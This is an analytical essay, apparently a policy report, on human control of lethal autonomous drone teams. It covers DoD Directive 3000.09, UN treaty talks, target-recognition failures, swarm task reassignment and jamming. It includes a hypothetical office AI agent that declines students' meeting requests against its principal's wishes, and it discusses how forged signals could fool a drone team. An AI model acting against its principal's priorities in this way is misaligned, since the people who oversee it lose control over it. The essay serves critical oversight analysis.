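In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials in the table may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The general rules on design, testing and care in use still apply under a waiver. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a section Congress has since enacted that covers notification of waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

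Outsiders can't tell whether the reviews are demanding. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss how the process applied to any particular weapon. The directive relies on the reviewing officials to decide case by case what "appropriate" means, so if they have ever approved a drone team for a mission like the launcher play, their reasoning would be the best available guide to the standard.

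### "These four launchers" and "any launcher"

Whether the twelve drones need senior review depends mainly on who selects the targets. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track those targets, rank them, determine when to fire and guide itself to them.

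Many of the choices that the authorizer leaves to the drones therefore do not make the team autonomous in the directive's sense.

Suppose an analyst finds four launchers in a satellite image and the authorizer orders the team to destroy them. The launchers are probably a specific target group, which the directive defines as a discrete group such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A team that can attack only targets selected this way is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

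If the authorizer orders the team to destroy any launcher it finds in the area, as in the original play, the team is autonomous because the drones select the targets themselves. The directive states that neither a general class of targets nor a specific type, such as one model of tank, is a specific target group. The team is autonomous even though the authorizer can recall it, because the definition includes weapons that an operator can override.

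The "any launcher" team doesn't clearly fit any of the exemptions. An official pressed for time might argue that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles applies, because destroying air defenses protects friendly drones. This is a strained reading, since the exemption seems meant for weapons that protect a vehicle from attack. But unlike the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles, it doesn't require the weapon to be intercepting a sudden or massed attack. It does still require an operator who can step in before unacceptable damage occurs, and it is doubtful that an operator could do so while the enemy is jamming the link.

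The "these four" version is less secure than it looks, because the launchers are mobile. At 30 km/h, a launcher can travel 20 km in 40 minutes, so one of the four may leave the area while a fifth arrives. If the drones can tell launchers from other vehicles but not from each other, they may strike the fifth launcher, which no operator selected.

The directive makes some allowance for this. It classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. A missile that searches a small patch of ground for a few seconds can plausibly meet that test, but twelve drones searching 24 square kilometers for 40 minutes probably can't. To keep the team semi-autonomous, planners might give it four small search boxes, fresh coordinates and only a few minutes to search.

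The category also applies to the weapon system as a whole, not to the play a commander chooses. A system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review, so drones that can run either play need it even if today's order names four launchers. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemption. With an orchestrator that takes orders in plain language, they could easily exceed it by accident, since "destroy those launchers" and "destroy launchers" differ by one word.

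The distinction matters because in the "these four" version, a person has looked at each launcher and decided that it should be a target. But that decision may be out of date by the time of the strike. A bus can stop beside a launcher the operator chose as easily as beside one the software found. The general duty to design for appropriate judgment and the rules on testing, training and legal review apply to both versions, but only the "any launcher" version has to satisfy three senior officials twice.

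Some analysts doubt that the categories suit present technology. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them without starting again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would matter if an army bought the orchestrator from one company and the drones from another, because reviewers who looked at each product separately might miss that together they select targets.

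### The directive under revision

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until September 3, to update it and required a review every year after that. On August 13, the official list in the Department of War's *DoW Directives* still dated the directive January 2023. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Xinhua's Tan Jingjing (谭晶晶, 2026), who was summarizing a Washington Post article.

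The memorandum gives some idea of where the revision may lead. It says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It asks for an updated directive that ensures the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It never mentions human judgment over the use of force, so a revision could keep the 2023 standard word for word or loosen it and still comply.

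The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action when needed. If the new directive applied that definition strictly to each mission, a drone team out of radio contact would fail it, because nobody could monitor or correct the team. Under a looser reading, the system would only have to be controllable when the link works.

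In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the rewrite would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and warned that an enemy could trigger incidents by manipulating the military's hastily fielded systems. He credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow termination, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

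The episode exposes a weakness in the claim that the Pentagon's standard is enough. The directive is department policy, so a president can order it rewritten in three months and a deputy secretary can waive parts of it. The law of war's rules on attack would still apply after any revision of the directive, but they do not explicitly require senior reviews, understandable interfaces or operator certification.

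Congress could put such requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its fiscal 2027 defense bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans retain authority over the use of lethal force. The effect on drone teams would depend on whether lawmakers meant authority over the mission or over each strike.

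The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on June 5, the day Trump signed the memorandum. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues as the Senate bill, but it has fewer specifics and would leave more to the department's discretion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* links the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy and describes the path to final passage as uncertain. Both bills were then committee drafts, and neither would bind anyone until the two chambers agreed on a common text and it became law.

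### The UN talks

Governments were meanwhile trying to agree on international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. Its expert group had spent three years on a draft. The December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), largely applies existing law to autonomous weapons. It forbids attacks on civilians and tells states not to acquire weapons they cannot use lawfully, except for the few they need for training and developing countermeasures. It also refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the Pentagon's preferred word with the campaigners'.

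The group's final session ran from August 31 to September 4, 2026. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the existing elements and proposed adding its ban on targeting people and its restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. On the last day, opposition from the United States and Russia raised doubts about reaching any agreement, Reuters reported (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

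Delegations agreed on the text after it had been weakened. According to the Washington Post article, American and Russian diplomats pushed through heavy cuts in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The cuts removed requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, and that their users take ethics into account. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) highlights the loss of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

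That last requirement would have mattered most for the launcher play. If it meant a person must look at each target before the strike, the "any launcher" version would have needed a working radio link. The "these four" version might have satisfied it, because a person had already reviewed the launchers.

The American position is easier to understand on human review than on reliability. Directive 3000.09 has never required a person to review every target, so a treaty requiring such review would have gone further than US policy. But the directive does require weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions, and Tan Jingjing notes that many of its provisions resemble those the negotiators deleted. A government can follow a rule at home and refuse to make it binding abroad without contradicting itself, but it is harder to argue that existing international law already contains the rule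 while insisting that a text about that law leave it out.

According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The report contains elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether the instrument should be binding. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty, though campaign groups were already criticizing leading countries for delay.

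Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats at the convention's November review conference in Geneva could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. On November 20 they extended the expert group's drafting work to 2028 and left the group to recommend whether the result should have legal force, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a binding text again in 2028.

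## Would the drone team's behavior change when the reasons change?

Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 specifies how reliably a drone team must respond when the reason for a strike disappears after approval. The tracking condition concerns this response. Supporters and opponents of lethal plays could both accept it as a test, but they disagree about how a drone team would perform.

### A test for tracking

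To test a play, start with a scene in which a strike would be right and change one fact so that it becomes wrong. Then ask three things about the change:

- Does the play represent it? Something in the play's rules, maps or categories must stand for it.
- Can the drones sense it, or can somebody tell them in time?
- Does the team act on it by holding fire, waiting or asking a person?

If the answer to any of these is no, the team will probably strike anyway.

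A drone team passes the test only if it holds fire in the changed scene and would have struck in the unchanged one. A team that holds fire in both has not responded to the change, and may have failed to recognize the launcher.

Here is how the twelve-drone play does, as the authorizer approved it:

| Change after approval | Does the play represent it? | Can the drones sense it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
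| The launcher's crew surrenders | No | Perhaps, at close range in good light | The team strikes |
| An ambulance stops beside the launcher | No, the list covers only fixed sites | Often by day, less reliably at night | The team strikes |
| A ceasefire begins | Only as a recall | No, the news must come by radio | The team stops if a recall gets through |
| The launcher is a decoy | Only if the software has a category for decoys | Perhaps, from its heat or radar signature | The team strikes a convincing decoy |
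| Commanders cancel the mission that the strikes were meant to support | Only as a recall | No, the news must come by radio | The team stops if a recall gets through |

As it stands, the play fails. Planners could repair some of these failures by telling the team to hold fire when people near a launcher raise their hands or walk away from it. The launcher would still be a lawful target, so the team should wait for the crew to get clear and then strike. But an enemy who learned of the rule could fake a surrender to save the launcher, and commanders would then be tempted to loosen the rule.

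Planners could also have the software look for ambulances. But a thermal camera registers heat instead of color, so it may not pick up a painted red cross at night.

Destroying a decoy achieves almost nothing, which is a reason not to strike it. Often the only loss is a munition. But suppose the authorizer accepted some risk to a nearby family to destroy a launcher. If the launcher is an inflatable decoy, the family bears that risk for nothing, even though the software recognized the family correctly.

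Cameras cannot detect a ceasefire, because the launcher looks the same before and after it. The team can respond only if someone hears the news, remembers that the drones are still flying and recalls them. This satisfies the tracking condition only while the radio link works.

A similar problem arises if commanders cancel the friendly flight that the strikes were meant to protect. One of the authorizer's more distal reasons disappears, but the play includes nothing about aircraft. Destroying the launchers may still be worthwhile, but somebody should decide that again. On Veluwenkamp's reading of the tracking condition, the change matters even if the authorizer hasn't heard about it.

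### Keeping every limit and missing the purpose

A drone team could make a defensible decision about every launcher and still defeat the purpose of the mission. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI agents in general, uses an imaginary office assistant to show how this can happen. The head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her mail and calendar. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent turns down a disproportionate number of their requests for supervision. She cares deeply about mentoring and would have objected to this pattern, but she couldn't have seen it from any single refusal.

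Drones could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the aircraft need a corridor along the eastern edge of the area, and the software assigns launchers by how quickly the drones can reach them. The drones destroy four launchers in the west, run out of munitions and leave one standing in the east. They have stayed inside the area, finished within 40 minutes and kept away from every protected site, but the corridor is still closed.

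The risk of harm can also accumulate across strikes. Suppose each strike has a 5% chance of killing a bystander, which the authorizer considers acceptable for destroying one launcher. If the risks are independent, five strikes have about a 23% chance of killing at least one bystander. The authorizer may never have accepted that combined risk, and applying a rule to each strike separately will not reveal it.

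Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" before the system starts work. It sets out the system's purposes and their priority, the boundaries on what it may do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The launcher play has boundaries, but its goal doesn't state the purpose. A better version would name the corridor, put the eastern launchers first, and limit the risk to bystanders over the whole mission. It might also require the team to ask a person before a third strike if the corridor is still closed.

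*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses drone swarms in crisis management, similarly concludes that people must control the mission's purpose, its boundaries, escalation and any morally significant classification, but need not direct every drone's movements. For the launcher play, these classifications would include "launcher", "ambulance" and "person who has surrendered".

Such an agenda resembles Devitt's advance control directive, but Baum and colleagues emphasize revision more because they expect the first version to be incomplete. The head of the research group reviews the agent's work, discovers commitments she had never put into words and adds them. She can also apologize to the students and offer them new meetings, but an army cannot undo a strike. It would have to do most of this learning in simulation, which Baum and colleagues also suggest.

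Their argument shows that obeying limits is not enough, but it is not evidence that an agenda would work for drones. They exclude systems in which several agents negotiate with one another, and a team that divides up its own targets is such a system. They also hold that people should postpone using high-risk agents until engineers can build ones that follow an agenda and let people check the results.

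### How the risk grows after approval

The facts behind an approval go out of date while the drones fly. Suppose that changes that should stop a strike arise at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour, and that the team detects and acts on a share *d* of them. It then misses changes at a rate of *r*(1 − *d*) per hour. If the changes are independent of one another, the chance that the team misses at least one within *t* hours is

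1 − exp(−*r t* (1 − *d*)).

Suppose *r* is 0.3, or one such change every 3 hours and 20 minutes on average, and *d* is 0.6. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Case | Chance of missing at least one change |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.0% |
| 40 minutes | 7.7% |
| 40 minutes, with *d* raised to 0.95 | 1.0% |
| 40 minutes, with *d* falling to 0.2 when the link fails after 10 minutes | 13% |
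| 40 minutes, with *r* tripling after a first strike at 10 minutes | 18% |

The team would have to miss only 1 in 20 changes, instead of 8 in 20, to fly for 40 minutes with no more risk than it now has in 5 minutes. Planners will usually find it easier to shorten the flight than to improve the drones that much.

The last two cases show what happens when *r* and *d* vary during the mission, as they probably would. A first strike may bring ambulances, send families running and persuade other crews to surrender. Jamming keeps the drones from learning about changes that they could learn about only by radio.

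The formula also assumes that the authorizer had the facts right at the start, and it gives a decoy and an ambulance equal weight. It counts missed changes rather than deaths, and many missed changes would do no harm because the team never strikes the launcher involved.

The risk in any one strike depends on how long ago somebody last checked the facts. A commander could therefore lower the risk without shortening the mission by having a person look at the area every five minutes and renew the approval, but renewing the approval without looking would not lower it.

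Supporters of plays can point out that the same formula applies to ordinary weapons. If nobody can redirect a missile and it cannot react to anything new, *d* is zero throughout its flight. Commanders can still use such a missile responsibly where *r* is low, for example against an isolated radar station, but *r* is probably too high in the area of the launcher play if civilians live there.

### What the software recognizes

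Many field reports from Ukraine are enthusiastic about target recognition. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that the software needs 2.2 seconds to detect Russian hardware. In Martyshchenko's (Мартищенко) report for Radio Svoboda on how Ukrainian forces use AI, one speaker says the software can detect a target a kilometer away that a pilot may not see at all. Neither claim shows how often the software is wrong, or what it does when something near the target should stop the strike.

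Research on recognition gives more reason for caution. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes a test set of 303 real photographs of seven types of tank, howitzer and other armored vehicle under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage. Most of the photographs are close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle is still clearly visible. The main difficulty is telling similar vehicles apart, because camouflage hides the details that distinguish them. A drone hunting launchers has to do this from the air and often from much farther away. It might find the vehicle under the net easily and still mistake a truck for a launcher.

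Training data are part of the problem. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* that an existing collection of military drone images does not cover the variety of real-world conditions. They also consider thermal and night-time images. Enemies can also use camouflage to make recognition harder. The patterns in *VFACamou* (2026), designed to hide soldiers, significantly reduced detection rates in tests on eight object detectors.

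Engineers call the general problem distribution shift, meaning that the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. According to *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), recent benchmarks suggest that even models built for a particular field perform unevenly under it. The paper studies tools that raise an alarm when incoming images stop resembling the training data, and measures how long they take to raise it.

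With an alarm like this, a drone that cannot interpret a scene could at least hold fire when the scene is unfamiliar. But the alarm might come too late if the drone is about to strike. It also responds to unusual images, so it could miss a morally important change that looks ordinary. For example, an ambulance on a farm road could resemble thousands of vans in the training data.

Recognition will probably improve. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train AI for drones. This should help drones recognize launchers and tanks, which appear often in such footage, but may help less with surrenders, which are presumably much rarer.

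More general AI might detect reasons that nobody listed, especially if an orchestrator used a language model to interpret the drones' sensor data. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and others in which language models did well on simple ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when cases included irrelevant details. Newer models may do better, but a battlefield contains a great deal of irrelevant detail.

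The Russian strike on the Zaporizhzhia gas station that Sparrow discussed gives some evidence from actual use. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), summarizing the New York Times, dates the strike to July 6 and describes the three deaths as the first of their kind that Ukraine has documented. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone, a Molniya, had chosen its target itself. Three days before the strike, Kostenko (Костенко, 2026) had reported a warning that Russian forces were using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia.

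Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with unencrypted, still readable object-recognition code. They may be able to check directly whether the software represented the reasons against the strike. If it had no category for civilians, a better camera would not have saved the three people who died. However, a single strike cannot show how often such software fails, and the published accounts rely on Ukrainian officials and on specialists who examined the wreckage.

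### When drones exchange tasks

A team could strike when it should wait even if each drone recognizes everything it should. *Swarm Robotics*, a UNIDIR study (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), describes several ways to organize a team. One drone can assign tasks to all the others, and if the enemy shoots it down, another takes over, perhaps the one with the lowest tail number. Alternatively, every drone can receive the goal, and the drones can divide the tasks by vote or auction. Engineers can also give each drone a library of behaviors, such as searching and tracking, and let it switch between them based on what it perceives.

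Reassigning tasks keeps a mission going when drones are lost, but the team can lose a reason to hold fire in the process. Suppose drone 4 detects the ambulance and holds fire. The enemy shoots down drone 4, and the team reassigns its target, the launcher, to drone 9, which approaches from the other side, where trees hide the ambulance. If the software passes on the task but not the reason for waiting, drone 9 will strike.

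An auction could cause the same mistake without any losses. Suppose a drone stops bidding for a launcher when it sees a reason to wait. The job then goes to a drone that sees no such reason, possibly because it has the worst view. Both examples are hypothetical. Testers who examined each drone separately would miss both faults.

Engineers could guard against this by making the drones share every decision to hold fire. One drone's hold would then block the strike until another drone with a clear view, or a person, lifted it. The drones would need a working link, and the team would be more cautious, since one false alarm can delay a strike on a launcher for several minutes.

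The wider worry is emergent behavior, meaning group behavior that nobody programmed and that arises from the drones' interactions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules for individual robots lead to the behavior of the group. Some experts they cite consider emergent behavior inherently unpredictable. Others think people can predict its simpler forms and control it through careful design and modeling. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not conclude that swarms are necessarily beyond human control.

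A drone team that uses a library of stored behaviors is more predictable than one that receives only a goal, but it adapts less well to situations the library doesn't cover. This trade-off matters for tracking because supporters of lethal plays need the team to respond to reasons that planners failed to list, and they also need to show in advance that it will. The safest compromise is probably a predictable team that holds fire whenever nothing in its library fits.

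The study appeared before any known routine use of swarms in combat. Swarmer's missions in Ukraine have since shown that small teams can work there, but the drones' roles are largely fixed, so the missions are little evidence of how twelve drones would reassign launchers under fire.

### When the link fails

Armed forces often respond to jamming by making drones less dependent on their operators. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade discussed one such drone, the Bumblebee, in March 2026. According to LB.ua, software helps it pick out a particular target, lock on and complete the strike, with or without a pilot and even under jamming. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognize targets and correct their routes despite jamming. It adds that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator.

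This independence makes jamming less effective, but it worsens the tracking problem. A jammed team can still strike, but it can no longer receive news of a ceasefire or a canceled mission. If it continues anyway, it fails both cases in the test, however good its cameras are.

The team could abandon the mission as soon as it loses contact, but then an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. A compromise is an approval that expires unless the operator's station keeps renewing it, say every five minutes. The drones could then work through brief interruptions, and a ceasefire would take effect at most five minutes late. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input when it cannot keep within the intended limits, so planners would only need to add continued contact to those limits.

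The signals must also be hard to fake. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list spoofing, hijacking and jamming among the threats to a swarm's communications. An enemy who could forge signals could switch the team off with a false recall, or keep it attacking after a ceasefire with a false renewal.

### What would settle the dispute

The recognition studies measure whether software can find vehicles and people, or handle unfamiliar images. The dispute is about whether a whole team holds fire when it should, and testing that would take a different kind of experiment.

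UNIDIR has published material useful for designing such a test. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes fictional military operations in which a commander might use autonomous weapons. It contains 43 scenarios, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*. Users can vary conditions such as civilian presence, the reliability of intelligence and the quality of communications, and each variable has a favorable, an adverse and an uncertain version. The compendium is meant for legal and operational discussion and contains questions without answers, but testers could turn its variations into trials. The uncertain versions would be especially valuable, because a team that cannot tell whether a van is an ambulance should wait or ask.

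A convincing experiment might work as follows:

1. The army flies the team with simulated weapons, over the kind of terrain where it intends to use the play.
2. An independent group writes a list of changes that should stop a strike. It shows half of them to the engineers beforehand and keeps the other half secret.
3. Testers run each scene with and without the change, and with the link working and jammed. In some runs they remove a drone just after it has decided to hold fire.
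4. Human operators judge the same scenes with the same sensor images and the same amount of time.
5. Everyone agrees on the pass mark before the first flight.

To be 95% confident that the team catches at least 95% of changes of one kind, testers would need 59 successes in a row, assuming that the trials are independent. Testing five kinds of change, each with and without a working link, would take 590 successful trials. Simulation could replace some of the flights if testers first showed that the simulator matched reality.

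If the team responded to the secret changes nearly as well as to the ones its engineers knew about, and still struck in the unchanged scenes, critics could no longer use the claim that no set of rules can capture moral judgment to show that the play fails the tracking condition in that kind of terrain. If the team handled only the known changes, lethal plays would be defensible only where planners can prevent surprises, which is close to what the ICRC recommends for weapons aimed at equipment.

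The human operators might also do no better than the drones. The fault would then be in the sensors or the pace of the mission, and requiring a person to approve each strike would not fix it. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest a similar comparison when they ask whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one. But if the operators and the drones both do badly, a commander has no reason under the tracking condition to prefer either, and the mission should not go ahead in that form.

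## Does the person who authorizes the play understand enough?

The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands the drone team, or could have understood it, and who knows that others may blame them for what it does. The people have to be tested separately from the team, because the team could hold fire at all the right moments without anyone knowing why it does so or when it would stop. Supporters of lethal plays think that training and a good display can prepare the authorizer to meet this condition. Opponents reply that nobody can foresee the behavior of such a team well enough to answer for strikes it chooses itself.

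### What there is to know

In 2018, delegates to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons said that an operator must know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and obey the law. Devitt (2021) quotes them in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and asks what it takes to know these things.

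The person who authorizes the twelve-drone play must know what the team can do, including how often it mistakes other vehicles for launchers, and what this play may cause in this area at this hour. They must also know that they will be held responsible for the result.

The second kind of knowledge is the easiest to lack without noticing. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the software recognizes 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of trucks for launchers, and the drones strike whatever it recognizes. An authorizer who hears these figures may conclude that nearly every strike will hit a launcher. But if the area contains 4 launchers and 200 trucks, the team will pick out about 4 of each, so about half of its strikes will hit trucks. With the same software, in an area with 4 launchers and 5 trucks, the team would probably hit no trucks.

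Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a commander who sets boundaries, target characteristics, "confidence thresholds" and abort procedures before a mission, and asks whether that counts as meaningful human judgment. The answer depends partly on whether the commander can work out what a threshold will lead to in practice. Knowing that the drones may strike only when the software is 90% confident is not enough to calculate how many trucks they will hit.

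An army can easily supply the third kind of knowledge by stating in the order who will answer for the strikes. Filler's (2026) chapter in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 remark that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. Rickover was talking about radiation safety, where the person in charge could usually find out what the equipment would do. Telling an authorizer that they are responsible does not help them find out what the drones will do.

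### Being right by luck

Devitt starts from the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. A soldier sees aid workers from Médecins Sans Frontières treating a man and concludes that he is a civilian. Even if he is, the soldier has only guessed correctly, because the organization also treats fighters. An authorizer can also be right by luck. If no civilian has died in ten missions, the authorizer may believe that the drones spare civilians, but perhaps there were no civilians in any of the ten areas.

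Even a well-founded true belief may fall short of knowledge. In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building when a normally reliable data feed warns of people in front of it. An enemy has taken over the feed and invented the warning, but people happen to be there. The soldier would have believed people were there even if the street had been empty. Devitt uses Nozick's idea of tracking to explain why the soldier's belief is not knowledge.

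The same test applies to an authorizer's beliefs about the drones. Suppose the team has always held fire near buses, and engineers updated its software last night. If the update had broken the rule about buses, would the authorizer still believe that the rule worked? If so, they do not know that it works today, even if it does. A short trial run after every update would fix this, because the authorizer's belief would then depend on how the current software behaves.

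None of this requires the authorizer to explain how the software recognizes a launcher. Devitt notes that even the developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could not say how it chose its next move. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain the process. Good evidence of how the drones behave can therefore replace an expert's knowledge of how their software works, which partly answers Kozlovski's question of how deep an authorizer's understanding must go.

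But a process is reliable only under certain conditions. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target using three sources: its own cameras, a human operator and other intelligence. If the enemy cuts the drone's communications, only the cameras remain, and the drone may have to withdraw. An authorizer who knows that the drone is reliable, but not that this depends on all three checks, might send it into heavy jamming.

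Devitt borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal" and "reflective" knowledge. A fighter pilot may learn over hundreds of hours how to evade detection without being able to put the skill into words, which is animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge adds an understanding of where a belief comes from and how it fits with everything else one knows. Devitt suggests that a drone could navigate on probabilities alone but should meet the reflective standard, with appropriate human input, before it targets anyone. It would be odd to ask less of the person who sends it. After fifty missions over one kind of terrain, the authorizer may have a good feel for the team, but needs reflective knowledge to recognize that the next mission is different.

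### Can someone else do the understanding?

The person who meets the tracing condition need not be the authorizer. It could be a designer.

For some weapons this is plausible. The Phalanx is an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles. As Devitt explains, it checks whether an object is approaching, could maneuver to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within certain limits. Devitt thinks only weapons could meet these criteria. If so, the gun's effects depend little on where the ship is, and an engineer who has never been to sea with it could understand them well.

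The effects of the launcher play depend heavily on where it runs. Its designers may know that the software mistakes 2% of trucks for launchers, but they don't know that a commander will use it near a depot with 200 trucks. They may not even know how it will behave in unfamiliar surroundings. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) both point out this weakness of AI weapons. A designer can therefore satisfy the tracing condition only for plays that have much the same effects everywhere or that won't start outside the conditions the designer has tested.

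Perhaps several people could together understand the play. In the example with the trucks, the engineer knows the error rate and an intelligence analyst knows about the depot. Between them, they have every fact needed to work out that half the strikes will hit trucks, but if they never speak, nobody has worked it out.

One argument for counting people's combined partial understanding as enough is that no single person completely understands an airliner either, yet people still hold airlines and manufacturers responsible for crashes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that a well-organized group can hold beliefs and bear responsibility as a group. On that view, an army might understand a drone team even if none of its members did.

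Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a single person to meet the condition, and the truck example shows why. If nobody has considered the error rate and the truck count together, nobody will cancel the play because of what they imply. If the army has a procedure for combining the two, someone will read the result, and that person can meet the condition. Without such a procedure, calling the army a group agent does not protect the truck drivers.

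So partial understanding spread across several people does not combine by itself, but they can pass on what they know. The authorizer needs to know what follows from the engineer's training and the analyst's sources, but does not need the training or the sources themselves. A useful briefing would describe the software's weaknesses in terms that someone can check against a map, such as "mistakes 1 truck in 50 for a launcher, and more under trees". Warnings can get lost along the way, though. If each of four people in a chain passes on nine-tenths of the warnings they receive, the authorizer hears only about two-thirds of the original warnings.

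### What the experiments on plays measured

Researchers have tested plays with human operators for more than twenty years. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Miller, who helped invent plays, was one of the researchers. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, steer robots from waypoint to waypoint, or do both.

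In the first experiment, people won more often and faster using the interface with plays when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defense. In the second, people did best when they could combine plays with manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that allowed different amounts of flexibility. The flexible ones were better with four robots, but not with eight robots.

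That last result is a reason for caution about having one person direct twelve drones, but the study is old and its robots and interface were simple. Later work was more encouraging. In 2009, Lisa Fern and Jay Shively compared levels of automation for supervising several uncrewed aircraft, and their results also favored plays. The US Air Force then developed IMPACT, which one operator used to defend a base by calling plays for twelve simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. In small trials, operators performed better with IMPACT than with a simpler system.

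OFFSET, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, prepared for swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. In a 2023 publication, Julie Adams and colleagues reported the workload of one team's swarm commander during the program's final field exercise. The commander supervised a mixed swarm of 100 robots and completed the missions, but *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of machines, notes that the commander's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes the system of another OFFSET team, which tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical maneuvers.

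These are considerable achievements, but the researchers measured wins, speed, workload and completed missions, while tracing depends on whether the operator understands enough about the robots. An operator can win at RoboFlag without being able to predict what any particular robot will do next, and plays reduce workload partly because the operator no longer has to think about that. When an overloaded swarm commander still completes the mission, it shows that the robots can manage without close attention. That helps the mission, but it weakens the claim that the commander understood what the robots were doing.

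More recent research still focuses on workload. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines how changes in the number of robots affect it. *GURU* comes closer to what tracing needs. Its operators can inspect each machine's observations, received messages, goal and predicted path, and can rerun test scenarios with different settings. An authorizer could use such tools before approving a play to see what the team does when a bus arrives. They would be less useful during the mission, because nobody can follow twelve predicted paths at once.

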